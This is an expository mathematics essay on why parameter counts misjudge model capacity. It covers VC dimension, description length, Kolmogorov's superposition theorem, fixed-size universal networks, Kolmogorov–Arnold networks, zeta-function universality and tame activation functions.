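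Now take the family with one parameter, a, that labels x as + when sin(ax) is positive and − otherwise. Suppose we want the labels +, − and + at the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Setting a = 101π works:

- At 0.1, ax = 10.1π. This is five full turns plus 0.1π, so the sine is positive.
- At 0.01, ax = 1.01π, just past half a turn, so the sine is negative.
- At 0.001, ax = 0.101π, so the sine is positive.

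The same method works for any number of points and any labels. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10^(−n). Start with the number 1, add 10^i whenever the i-th point should have the label −, and multiply the total by π to get a. At the j-th point, ax is then π times a sum of several terms:

- Every later point with the label − contributes 10, 100 or a higher power of ten. These are all even numbers, so they only add full turns.
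- The j-th point itself contributes exactly 1 if its label should be −, and nothing otherwise.
- The earlier points and the initial 1 contribute some selection of 0.1, 0.01 and so on, with the last of these always present. Their sum is more than 0 but less than 0.112.

Without the contribution of 1, the angle is a little above zero, so the sine is positive. With it, the angle is a little more than half a turn, so the sine is negative. Therefore, for every labelling of the n points, some value of a produces it. Since n can be as large as we like, the VC dimension is infinite.

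This is Boué's trick again, because the labels are stored in the digits of a/π. When a/π is 101, the tens digit is 0, so the first point is +, the hundreds digit is 1, so the second is −, and the thousands digit is 0, so the third is +. The last digit is always 1, whatever the labels are. The only difference from Boué's trick is that the information is in the digits of a very large number instead of a very long fraction.

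Decimal digits waste space here because each is only ever 0 or 1. The proof also works with powers of 2 instead of 10, using the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Encoding n labels then takes an (n + 1)-bit integer, which is almost the minimum that the counting bound allows. If a/π must be a 64-bit integer, the VC dimension falls from infinity to 63 or 64.

Even with infinite VC dimension, the family cannot label every set of points at will. Corfield and colleagues overstate the result when they say that these sine classifiers shatter any finite set of distinct points along the axis. For example, no value of a gives the labels +, +, − and + at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ignoring full turns, the first two labels require a to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third requires it to be at least π/3. Then 4a lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative. By a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, the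 claim holds for almost all sets of points, but evenly spaced points are among the exceptions. Boué's formula avoids this restriction by putting x in an exponent. As x goes up in equal steps, 2^(xτ) grows by a constant factor, just as the points in the proof shrink by a constant factor.

### Parameter counts as a measure of simplicity

Until then, counting parameters had been a respectable way to measure simplicity. In the 1920s Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch argued that scientists should consider simpler laws more probable before seeing any data, and they took a law with fewer adjustable parameters to be simpler. Karl Popper used the same count in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), but he valued simple theories because they ruled out more and were easier to test, not because they were more likely to be true. He thought a theory was scientific only if observations could refute it.

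Popper defined the *dimension* of a theory as the largest number d such that no set of d observations can refute it. He thought the number of adjustable parameters would show how testable a theory was. An ellipse in a plane has five parameters, so he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five.

Popper's definition resembles the VC dimension, but it is based on the smallest set of observations that could refute a theory, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the theory can fit however the points are labelled. Corfield and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Three points in a row labelled +, − and + are enough to refute the theory that a flat boundary separates the + points from the − points. This holds in a space of any number of dimensions, so the Popper dimension is always 2, while the VC dimension grows without limit as the space gains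 dimensions. Popper also misapplied his own definition when he gave an elliptical orbit a dimension of five. Three positions in a straight line would refute such an orbit, so its dimension is two, or three according to Corfield and colleagues if measurements can't be exact.

Popper had also described sine oscillations as simple, without considering how many observations it would take to refute them. The labels +, +, − and + at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 would refute the sine family, so it is easy to test, in Popper's sense, for a scientist who can choose where to look. But someone who only receives data at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on can never refute it. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows that if a family has a finite VC dimension, then some further observations could refute it, whatever the data so far, but that the converse fails.

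Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have made a mistake, or may have had in mind scientists who choose their experiments in order to break a theory. Machine learning usually starts from data already collected, and there the VC dimension is the relevant measure. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) takes the harsher view that Popper made a mistake that is sometimes made in classical statistics. Counting parameters can also overstate a model's capacity. Corfield and colleagues cite support vector machines, classifiers that can have a great many parameters and a low VC dimension.

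Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the parameter count is so unreliable because it depends on how a family of functions is encoded, and no encoding is uniquely correct. For example, Cantor's interleaving can reduce a family's hundred parameters to one without changing the functions in it. The VC dimension stays the same because it depends only on which functions are in the family.

### Counting bits instead

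In the Marginal Revolution post, the economist Alex Tabarrok concluded from Piantadosi's result that Occam's razor is wrong. Since a model with one parameter can overfit, he argued, we should not necessarily prefer models with fewer parameters even when they fit just as well. One reply is that careful versions of Occam's razor have always counted bits. A parameter can be a yes-or-no answer or a number with a thousand digits, so parameters should not all count equally. This reply accurately describes the tradition that began with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on induction, but it fits Popper and Jeffreys less well, since they did count parameters.

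The most developed version of bit counting in statistics is the *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out its earliest form. Among the available hypotheses, choose the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the second term is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the data that actually occurred. For a polynomial, the first term includes every coefficient at its chosen precision, so adding digits makes the hypothesis more complex in the same way as adding coefficients.

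Rissanen also worked out how many digits a parameter deserves. Stating it to within δ takes about log₂(1/δ) bits. Rounding it makes the fit slightly worse, which for an ordinary statistical model adds an amount proportional to nδ² to the description of n data points. The total is smallest when δ is about 1/√n. That is also roughly how accurately n observations can determine the parameter, so further digits would describe only noise. The cost is therefore

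½ log₂ n bits per parameter, plus a constant.

One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. A model whose one parameter is the proportion of 1s can encode the string in about 7,220 bits, plus fewer than 7 for the parameter. Storing the parameter in double precision would waste about 46 bits.

The rule of half log n is not a safe replacement for counting parameters, because it still treats every parameter the same. For 1,000 data points, it allots 5 bits to α in Boué's formula, but α needs 8,000. The rule's derivation assumes that a small rounding error only modestly worsens the fit. In Boué's formula, each further data point multiplies the effect of an error by 2^τ, so α must be far more precise than 1/√n. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular score for choosing between models, has the same penalty per parameter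 and therefore the same problem. Applied mechanically, it would rank Boué's formula above almost any model that doesn't encode the data in a parameter's digits.

The original two-part sum avoids this mistake. Listing Boué's 1,000 points takes 8,000 bits. With the plain bit-shift decoder, the parameter also takes 8,000 bits, and the decoder adds a little more. The smooth formula needs three more bits per value to guarantee the same accuracy, or 11,000 in all. Neither method compresses the data, so by this standard neither captures any pattern in them.

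Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008) reach a similar conclusion in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. They define *predictive information* as the amount that the past of a series reveals about its future. When a series comes from an ordinary model with unknown parameters, this amount grows with the logarithm of the series' length, at a rate proportional to the number of parameters. They link this to Rissanen's result. If someone instead picks the parameter of the bit-shift decoder at random and reads each output to 8 bits, every output uses bits that no earlier one has revealed, so the predictive information is exactly zero even though the decoder has one parameter.

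Piantadosi thought his result was a warning about software that searches for equations to fit data. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) agreed that a human mathematician was unlikely to be fooled but that an algorithm might well choose such an equation. An algorithm could do so if it rewards a good fit and a short formula but ignores the length of the constants. Penalizing long constants would prevent this. Ordinary number formats also give some protection, because an algorithm that stores its constants in double precision can use this trick to fit only about six values at 8 bits each.

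Counting bits also has a weakness, because the count depends on the language. A hypothesis that is short in one encoding can be long in another, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that whether an individual model is simple always depends on the encoding. Grünwald describes a partial remedy. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a given dataset differ by at most a constant, however large the dataset. The choice of language is therefore unimportant for very large datasets, but this helps little with small ones, since the constant could easily be larger than the few thousand bits in a drawing of an elephant.

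Sterkenburg and colleagues use this point against recent explanations of deep learning, including Wilson's, which hold that huge networks do well on new data because training favours models with short descriptions. Theorems based on the VC dimension connect the capacity of a family of models to good predictions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none that connects the simplicity of an individual model to them. Compression bounds do apply to individual models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data are short in an encoding chosen beforehand, and whether they are short depends on the problem.

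This objection concerns prediction. It does not affect the limit on storage, because the counting bound holds for any encoding fixed before seeing the data.

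## Kolmogorov's superposition theorem and networks of fixed size

Boué's formula fits a finite list of values, while a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 covers whole functions. It states that any continuous function of several variables can be built exactly from addition and a fixed number of continuous functions of one variable. Hilbert had conjectured in 1900 that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built even from functions of two. Kolmogorov's student Vladimir Arnold refuted this, and Kolmogorov then showed that functions of one variable are enough.

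Mathematicians later used the theorem to design neural networks with a fixed number of parameters that can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy.

### What the theorem says

Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, illustrate the idea with multiplication. For positive numbers, xy = exp(log x + log y), so two logarithms, an addition and an exponential replace a function of two variables. Logarithms happen to suit multiplication, but Kolmogorov's inner functions suit every target. For d variables between 0 and 1, his formula is

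f(x_1, …, x_d) = Σ_q g_q(ψ_1q(x_1) + … + ψ_dq(x_d)),

where q runs from 0 to 2d. With two variables there are ten *inner functions* ψ, which are the same for every f, and five *outer functions* g, which depend on f.

Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, describes the inner functions as staircases, flat over many short intervals with steep rises between them. The sum of a staircase in x and a staircase in y is constant on each small box where both staircases are flat. With suitable step heights, each box gets its own number, much as a tens digit and a units digit identify a number below 100. The outer function takes the box's number and returns the value of f there.

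This fails where x or y is on a rise. Kolmogorov therefore used five shifted copies of the staircases, arranged so that each coordinate is on a rise in at most one copy. So at any point, at most two copies fail and at least three work.

Each outer function returns a third of f's value on each box, and at most a third of f's maximum size elsewhere. The five outputs then add up to f with an error of at most about two-thirds of that maximum. Finer staircases can approximate the remaining error in the same way, and each round reduces the error by about a third. Infinitely many rounds make the formula exact. The same inner functions must work for every round, so they have steps at every scale and their graphs are fractals.

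No single continuous sum can identify every point of the square, because no continuous map from the square to an interval is one-to-one. Each of Kolmogorov's five sums is therefore an incomplete code, but together they identify every point. The sums are part of the decoder, because one can fix them before choosing f. Everything specific to f is in the outer functions, and Poggio and Girosi point out that these take at least as many bits to represent as f does.

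Later versions of the theorem use fewer functions. G. G. Lorentz replaced the outer functions with a single one in 1962, and a version from 2009 also uses a single inner function, shifted by different amounts. A target function of 100 variables then depends on one function of one variable. As with Boué's single parameter, the low count does not show how much information that function holds.

Kolmogorov's superposition is a way of composing and adding functions. Interpretability researchers use the word "superposition" for something unrelated. In *feature superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons in a layer by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron values. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for tens of billions that are all within about six degrees of perpendicular to one another. The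 features interfere only slightly, provided few of them are active at once. Feature superposition needs only ordinary precision and doesn't hide information in the late digits of numbers. It does make single neurons hard to interpret, because each one responds to many features.

### Why the functions cannot be smooth

Building a function from functions of fewer variables can require using less smooth ones. In 1954 A. G. Vitushkin proved that some functions of two variables with r continuous derivatives cannot be built from functions of one variable that also have r continuous derivatives. Poggio and Girosi explain that Vitushkin measured the simplicity of a class of functions by dividing the number of derivatives, s, by the number of variables, d. Combining functions with a higher ratio cannot produce every function with a lower one. The same ratio determines the best possible error rate,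 n^(−s/d), for approximation schemes whose n parameters vary continuously with the target function.

Counting bits explains why. Suppose we want to specify a function to within 0.0001, and its slope is at most 1. A function of one variable takes about 10,000 bits, but some functions of two variables take at least 25 million. Fifteen one-variable functions with equally gentle slopes can't hold that much, even if we store each more accurately to stop the errors from adding up. Rougher functions can hold more, because their values change more over short distances.

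Vitushkin and G. M. Henkin later showed that the inner functions cannot all have continuous derivatives, but B. L. Fridman proved in 1967 that they can be Lipschitz. Actor (2017), in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*, notes that earlier explicit constructions had achieved only the weaker Hölder continuity, and that functions this rough take a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to evaluate. Even with smoother inner functions, the outer functions must be rough for some targets.

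### One inner function and the Cantor set

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, gives a version in which the packing is easy to see. It starts from Cantor's merging of digits, which one can write as a sum. Take x = 0.271 and y = 0.845. One inner function spaces out the digits with zeros, and a shift moves those of y one place to the right:

0.207010 + 0.080405 = 0.287415.

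An outer function can now separate the digits and return f(x, y). This works for every function f, continuous or not. But the outer function usually has jumps even when f is smooth, because separating the merged digits is discontinuous.

Schmidt-Hieber removes these jumps by writing the coordinates in binary, doubling every digit and reading the result in base 3. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, 1/2. Doubling the digits gives 0.0222… and 0.2000…, which in base 3 are 1/3 and 2/3. The method never produces a number between 1/3 and 2/3, so the outer function can take quite different values at those two points and still be continuous.

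All the codes belong to the *Cantor set*, the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 using only 0s and 2s. On this set, the outer function is Henri Lebesgue's space-filling curve followed by f, so it is continuous if f is. Hilbert's curve would not work here, because a point's position along it is not the sum of a function of x and a function of y.

The inner function still has jumps, and the outer function is less smooth than f. If f has two variables and limited slope, the outer function is Hölder continuous with an exponent of only about 0.32. Schmidt-Hieber shows that this loss of smoothness doesn't worsen the achievable rate of approximation, because the Cantor set is so sparse. If f has more than one derivative, however, the extra smoothness doesn't carry over to the outer function.

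Schmidt-Hieber also turned the formula into a ReLU network. The early layers extract the first K binary digits of each coordinate and merge them, using a number of nonzero weights proportional to Kd. These weights are the same for every target. The last hidden layer stores the outer function and has 2^(Kd) + 1 neurons, which is 1,048,577 for two variables with ten digits each. The network's weights can reach about 42 million, which ordinary number formats can handle.

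So the parameter count becomes large again once ordinary neurons have to store the outer function. The weights in this network also vary continuously with the target, so it cannot do better than the n^(−s/d) limit.

### The dispute over neural networks

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could explain what multilayer networks can do, because its formula looks like a network with two hidden layers. Girosi and Poggio (1989) replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* that the theorem was irrelevant, for two reasons.

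One reason was that Kolmogorov's inner functions are far too rough for a network that learns from examples. Such a network should give similar outputs for similar inputs, or noise will disrupt it and it will not generalise. The roughness also means that a computer storing the functions at limited precision will get poor accuracy.

The other reason was that a learning network has fixed units with adjustable parameters, whereas the whole form of Kolmogorov's outer functions changes with the target function. Training a network based on his theorem would mean learning a function at least as complex as the target. In their longer treatment the same year, Poggio and Girosi called an exact representation that is stable and usable "hopeless".

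Kurkova replied that networks need only approximate their target functions. Kolmogorov's functions are limits of staircase functions, so the construction can stop after finitely many stages. Sums of sigmoids, the S-shaped activations common at the time, can approximate any finite staircase as closely as needed. The inner functions are then smooth, and the step heights of the outer functions become adjustable weights.

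This answers both objections, but the network no longer has a fixed size. Kurkova estimates nm(m + 1) neurons in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)^n in the second, where n is the number of variables and m grows with the accuracy required and with how quickly f varies. For m = 21, the estimates are 924 and 213,444 neurons with two variables, and 4,620 and about 10^16 with ten. She acknowledged that other mathematicians had already proved that one hidden layer is enough for approximation, but thought Kolmogorov's method had the advantage of showing how to construct the network and how many neurons it needs.

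Girosi and Poggio's second objection matters more for parameter counting. Kolmogorov's formula has a fixed size only if we don't count the information in the outer functions. When Kurkova included that information, her networks had to grow.

### An activation function that contains a catalogue

Maiorov and Pinkus (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, found another way to keep the size fixed. They proved that a single activation function lets a network with two hidden layers approximate any continuous function of d variables to any accuracy. The activation function rises steadily from 0 to 1 and is *analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point.

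People usually give the size as 3d neurons in the first hidden layer and 6d + 3 in the second. The second layer has three neurons for each of Kolmogorov's 2d + 1 outer functions, and each of these neurons receives a sum over 3d first-layer neurons, three for each variable. But *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) quotes the theorem in a form where the first-layer weights may differ from one second-layer neuron to another, so the first layer can have more than 3d distinct neurons. Following the construction literally for two variables gives 30 neurons in the first layer and 15 in the second. Either way, the size depends only on d.

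Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, explain how the activation makes this possible:

- List all polynomials with rational coefficients as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Every continuous function on an interval has polynomials from this list as close to it as one likes.
- Store the k-th polynomial in the shape of the activation between 4k and 4k + 2. For x between −1 and 1, let σ(x + 4k + 1) = a + bx + c·u_k(x), with the constants a, b and c chosen separately for each k so that the curve keeps rising.
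- To use the k-th polynomial, shift the input by 4k + 1, subtract a + bx and divide by c.

This construction uses a smooth activation. An analytic activation can't exactly match a different polynomial on each interval, so it stores close approximations instead. Kolmogorov's theorem extends the method to several variables, because its inner and outer functions each take one variable and can therefore be looked up in the list.

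The shift therefore selects an entry from a catalogue stored in the activation. The catalogue is fixed before anyone chooses a target and contains something close to every possible target, so we can't tell from it which one the network approximates. That information is in the shift and the other weights.

The index must have enough bits to distinguish all possible targets. For functions of one variable with slope at most 1, an accuracy of 0.001 requires at least 2^500 catalogue entries, so some indexes have at least 500 bits. A simple target near the start of the catalogue can have a much shorter index.

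The activation also rises by only 1 in total, so at least one of the 2^500 entries must occupy a rise of at most 2^(−500), and the network has to magnify that rise enormously to read it. Double precision fails long before this point, because a shift above 2^53 leaves no binary places for the fractional part of x.

Maiorov and Pinkus's proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute the activation, but Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov later constructed computable versions. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) shows that one hidden neuron with three adjustable numbers can approximate any continuous function of one variable on an interval. The network computes c₀ + c₁σ(t − θ), where σ is the activation, θ selects the catalogue entry, c₁ scales it, and c₀ shifts it. The activation is smooth but only almost increasing. *Approximation capability of two hidden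 layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights* (2021) extends the approach to several variables. It lists the polynomials using the Calkin–Wilf sequence, in which a simple rule generates every positive rational number exactly once.

A short program can therefore generate the infinite catalogue, so the decoder can have a short description. But the description of the whole model also includes the index, so it is long whenever the index is long.

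### Sine, arcsine and a triangle wave

Yarotsky proved that a network of fixed size can do the same with two simple activations, sine and arcsine. He divides the interval into small pieces, numbers them 1 to N, and uses a single weight to set the function's value on all of them, so the activations no longer contain a catalogue.

The staircase that numbers the pieces comes from arcsin(sin πx)/π, a triangle wave whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. Adding x cancels the downward slopes and leaves flat steps. As in Kolmogorov's construction, rises separate the steps, and Yarotsky handles them by combining several shifted copies.

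The weight s can set the values because of a fact about remainders. If we multiply √2 and √3 by s and keep only the fractional parts, then as s increases, the two parts eventually come as close as we like to any chosen pair of numbers between 0 and 1. For example, s = 27.082 gives 38.2997 and 46.9074, whose fractional parts are within 0.01 of 0.3 and 0.9. The same works for N numbers if they are *rationally independent*, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients equals zero only when all the coefficients are zero. Yarotsky uses sin(w), sin(2w), sin(3w) and so on, which are rationally independent for a suitable w, and applies a triangle wave instead of dropping the whole parts.

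Only about one value of s in 2^700 will bring 100 fractions within 1/256 of chosen values, so a suitable s will usually have about 700 bits before the binary point. Such an s also multiplies any error in the sines by as much as 2^700, so w and the sines need similar precision. The counting bound still holds, and the information is in the weights, where Yarotsky says a huge complexity is hidden.

Finding s is much harder than finding Boué's parameter, which one can calculate directly from the data. Yarotsky's proof gives a method in principle, but he considers it infeasible even for fairly small N. Trying values one by one would take about 10^42 attempts for just 20 fractions.

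Yarotsky also proved that most activations in practical use, including ReLU and the standard sigmoid, lack this ability. A fixed-size network that uses them can change the sign of its output only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, and some target functions oscillate more often than that. The limit doesn't apply to sine because sine oscillates forever. Yarotsky left open whether sine would be enough on its own.

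Shen and colleagues achieved the result with one simple activation and worked out the network's exact size. Their activation is a triangle wave for positive inputs and x/(|x| + 1), a curve that levels off, for negative inputs. The central step again uses one weight, w. They proved that varying w can bring the triangle wave's values at w/(π + 1), w/(π + 2), …, w/(π + K) as close as desired to any K chosen values between 0 and 1. The proof relies on π being *transcendental*, meaning it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

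For functions of one variable, their network has 5 hidden layers of at most 36 neurons each. Kolmogorov's theorem extends this to d variables with 11 hidden layers of at most 36d(2d + 1) neurons each. The larger network has 5,437(d + 1)(2d + 1) adjustable parameters, and the rest are set to zero. Two variables require at most 360 neurons per layer and 81,555 adjustable parameters, while images of 28 by 28 pixels require about 6.7 billion adjustable parameters. Yarotsky stated that his network's size grows in proportion to d², without giving the constants, although Shen and colleagues wrote that he had not stated how it depends on d.

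Shen and colleagues warn of a "curse of memory", in which the precision needed may grow exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a ten-dimensional cube can be divided into 50^10 small cubes of side 0.02, each with a bump of height +0.01 or −0.01. The bumps can have gentle slopes, but recording all their signs takes about 10^17 bits. By the counting bound, a network that can approximate every such function with an error below 0.01 must be able to store that many bits. The formula gives about 1.26 million adjustable parameters for ten variables, so each would need about 78 billion bits on average.

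Adding neurons can reduce the size of the weights. Shen and colleagues show that several multiplications by smaller numbers can replace one multiplication by a large number, and that repeating this makes the largest weights exponentially smaller as the network grows. But adding neurons can't reduce the total number of bits below the counting bound.

They also trained ordinary-sized networks with their activation. On a rapidly oscillating function of two variables, the average squared error was about a fifth of an equivalent ReLU network's. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, replacing a few of the ReLUs raised accuracy from 93.27% to 93.35%. These experiments show that the activation can be useful, but they don't test the theorem, because training at ordinary precision doesn't search for the enormous weights in the proof. Shen and colleagues say that being able to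 compute the network doesn't mean an algorithm can learn its weights.

Later work has extended the result and changed where the information is stored. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) proves that networks of fixed size with Shen and colleagues' activation can match both the values and the slopes of a sufficiently smooth target function. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two other approaches. In one, from 2022, the weights are explicit whole numbers, but the activation changes with the accuracy required. In the other, from 2025, a fixed network uses only ReLU, but the user has to supply an encoding of the target function as part of the input. This second approach doesn't contradict Yarotsky, because the information is in the input rather than in the weights or the activation.

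### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024 Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, or KANs. A KAN applies a learned function of one variable to each signal and adds the results, whereas an ordinary network multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function.

KANs borrow the theorem's idea of combining one-variable functions by addition. But they can have any number of layers, and training adjusts all their functions, so they don't keep the theorem's universal inner functions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that methods which replace those inner functions give up Kolmogorov's exact formula for a practical approximation. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to a KAN of fixed size.

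A KAN usually represents each function as a *spline*, a chain of polynomial pieces joined smoothly. A cubic spline with five pieces has eight coefficients. A KAN laid out like Kolmogorov's formula for two variables has 15 of these functions, so it has 120 coefficients, or 3,840 bits at 32 bits each. A KAN can't use extra digits the way Boué's formula does, because each coefficient controls the height of one smooth bump. The bumps add up to 1 at every point, so if no coefficient changes by more than a small amount, the spline's value doesn't either. Later layers can magnify the change, but only as much as their slopes allow. Approximating a more complicated function requires more pieces, neurons or layers, and so more parameters.

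Supporters of KANs make a form of the effort claim when they say that people can understand the network because they can plot and examine every function in it. *Singularity Formation* (2026), which makes the case for KANs, describes them as interpretable and useful for scientific discovery, but acknowledges that its examples are scientific and fairly small. Ideally, a researcher would recognise each plotted curve as a sine, a square or another familiar function, and could then write the whole network as a formula.

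*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) found that this often fails. Standard KANs can predict accurately with learned functions that correspond to no meaningful expression, even for a simple target such as sin(x)/x. Part of the problem is that splines are flexible enough to fit the data without taking a recognisable form. The paper proposes a network that chooses from a list of familiar functions during training and uses splines only where nothing on the list fits. This makes a readable formula more likely, but only for targets that the list can express.

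*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tested KANs inside language models, in place of the usual blocks that process each token after attention. KANs made it possible to measure the learned functions across a whole small model, and the paper found that these functions had a smooth structure with few dimensions. It calls the overall picture "deliberately conservative" and sees KANs as mainly valuable for such measurements. Some of the smoothness may come from the way KANs represent functions, since a curve with few coefficients can't be very rough. Even when the shape of each function is known, most of a prediction remains unexplained, because it depends on the way many functions combine across layers.

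## Decoders made of unusual functions, and whether inspection can see through them

Yarotsky's networks use sine and arcsine, which are on every scientific calculator. Someone hiding data in a model might prefer a decoder made of stranger functions, which an inspector might worry about being unable to read. The usual dividing line between familiar and strange functions is whether a function is *elementary*, meaning it can be built in finitely many steps from arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses. Joseph Liouville showed in the 1830s that some simple functions have integrals that are not elementary. One such integral is the area under the bell curve e^(−t²), which defines the *error function*, erf.

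Whether a function is elementary has little to do with how much data a model built from it can store. Boué's formula is elementary, and so is the rule based on sin(ax), which has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter. The error function is not elementary, but a fixed-size network that uses it can't store unlimited data in this way. Whether the function oscillates forever matters much more, as the most famous non-elementary example also shows.

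### Voronin's theorem

The *Riemann zeta function* takes a complex number s. When the real part of s is above 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and there is exactly one analytic way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is not elementary. In 1975 Sergei Voronin proved that a single real number can make it imitate almost any analytic function. Matsumoto (2014), in *A survey on the theory of universality for zeta and L-functions*, states the theorem for a disc centred on 3/4 with a radius below 1/4. Let f be any function that is continuous on the disc, analytic inside it and never zero. Then for any accuracy ε there is a real number τ such that

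|ζ(s + iτ) − f(s)| < ε for every s in the disc.

The function f is the data, τ is the parameter and zeta is the decoder. Later versions replace the disc with any closed region without holes in the strip where the real part lies between 1/2 and 1. A line segment counts as such a region, and because it has no interior, f only has to be continuous and nonzero on it. To store a sound recording with values between 0 and 1, one could add 1 to every value to keep it nonzero, lay the recording along a segment and look for a suitable τ.

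The proof relies on the same fact about remainders as Yarotsky's. When the real part of s is above 1, zeta equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Shifting s by iτ rotates p^(−s) through an angle of τ log p. The numbers log p are rationally independent because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Ignoring full turns, some τ therefore brings any finite set of these angles as close as desired to any chosen values. In Voronin's strip the infinite product no longer converges, but finite products still approximate zeta on average, and suitable angles make such a product approximate f.

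The condition that f has no zeros is necessary because zeta has no zeros in this strip, and an analytic function without zeros can't closely approximate one with an isolated zero inside the region. The absence of zeros follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November 2026 with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers.

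Bhaskar Bagchi had shown decades earlier that the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, a positive proportion of shifts τ bring ζ(s + iτ) within ε of ζ(s) across any such region. Since the hypothesis is true, so is this statement. The definition of zeta fits on one line, but mathematicians took from 1859 to 2026 to settle where its zeros are.

### How large the shift must be

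Voronin's proof gives no information about the size of τ, because it relies on a theorem about rearranging series that doesn't show how to find the rearrangement. Matsumoto describes an explicit bound by Ramūnas Garunkštis. It applies to the logarithm of zeta on a tiny disc of radius 0.0001, and to analytic targets whose size is at most 1 on a larger disc of radius 0.06. Some suitable τ is then at most

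exp(exp(10/ε^13)).

For ε = 1/2, this bound has about 10^35,577 digits. The target hardly varies over such a small disc, so recording it to within 1/2 takes only about three bits. The bound is probably far too high. Garunkštis also showed that the long-run proportion of suitable shifts is at least exp(−1/ε^13). When ε = 1/2, this is about one in 10^3,558, which would still make a search hopeless.

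Lamzouri, Lester and Radziwill (2016), in *An effective universality theorem for the Riemann zeta function*, studied how quickly the share of suitable shifts between T and 2T approaches its limit as T grows. For a smoothed version of this share, they proved that the error shrinks like a small power of log T. The power is at most 3/44, so for this bound to guarantee an error below one in a thousand, T would need more than 10^43 digits, ignoring an unknown constant. They thought a rate better than logarithmic would be very difficult to prove, and had no idea what the correct rate should be.

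Other results narrow the range in which to search for a suitable shift. According to *Notes on Universality in Short Intervals and Exponential Shifts* (2023), Antanas Laurinčikas proved that, for any positive δ, suitable shifts exist between T and T + T^(1/3+δ) once T is large enough. *Effective weak universality in short intervals* (2024) derives a weaker kind of approximation with an explicit limit on the shift.

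Anyone who has τ can in principle recover f by computing zeta at the shifted points. But the standard method, the Riemann–Siegel formula, adds up about √(τ/2π) terms, or about 4 × 10^49 if τ has 100 digits. A zeta decoder would therefore be as hard for its builder to use as for an inspector to read. With Boué's formula, by contrast, a computer can easily read a parameter of thousands of digits.

### Tame functions

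Logicians have a precise way to rule out endless oscillation, which starts from a fact about polynomials. The solutions of any polynomial inequality in one variable form a finite number of intervals and single points. For example, x³ − x > 0 holds when x is between −1 and 0 and when x is above 1, so its solutions form two intervals.

Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* how to extend this property to other functions. The definition starts with a collection of sets that includes everything defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. Combining sets in the collection with "and", "or" and "not" must always give another set in the collection, and so must projecting a set onto fewer dimensions, like casting a shadow. Such a collection is *o-minimal* if every set of real numbers in it is a finite union of intervals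 and points. A function is *tame* if its graph belongs to an o-minimal collection.

Sine isn't tame, because it is zero at infinitely many isolated points. Restricting it to a fixed interval, such as 0 to 2π, makes it tame. Restricting a function to a short interval doesn't always make it tame, since sin(1/x) oscillates infinitely often for x between 0 and 1.

The exponential function is a harder case. Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that a set defined by exponentials, products and projections always has finitely many pieces, which doesn't follow merely from the fact that the exponential never oscillates. His theorem covers every activation function built from exponentials, logarithms and arithmetic, including the sigmoid and tanh. A later theorem by Patrick Speissegger extends this to integrals of tame functions, including erf, which is part of the GELU activation used in the GPT models.

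Being elementary and being tame are therefore independent properties:

| Function | Elementary? | Tame? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Yes |
| Sine on the whole line | Yes | No |
| Sine on a fixed interval | Yes | Yes |
| GELU | No | Yes |
| Zeta up to a fixed height | No | Yes |
| Zeta at unlimited height | No | No |

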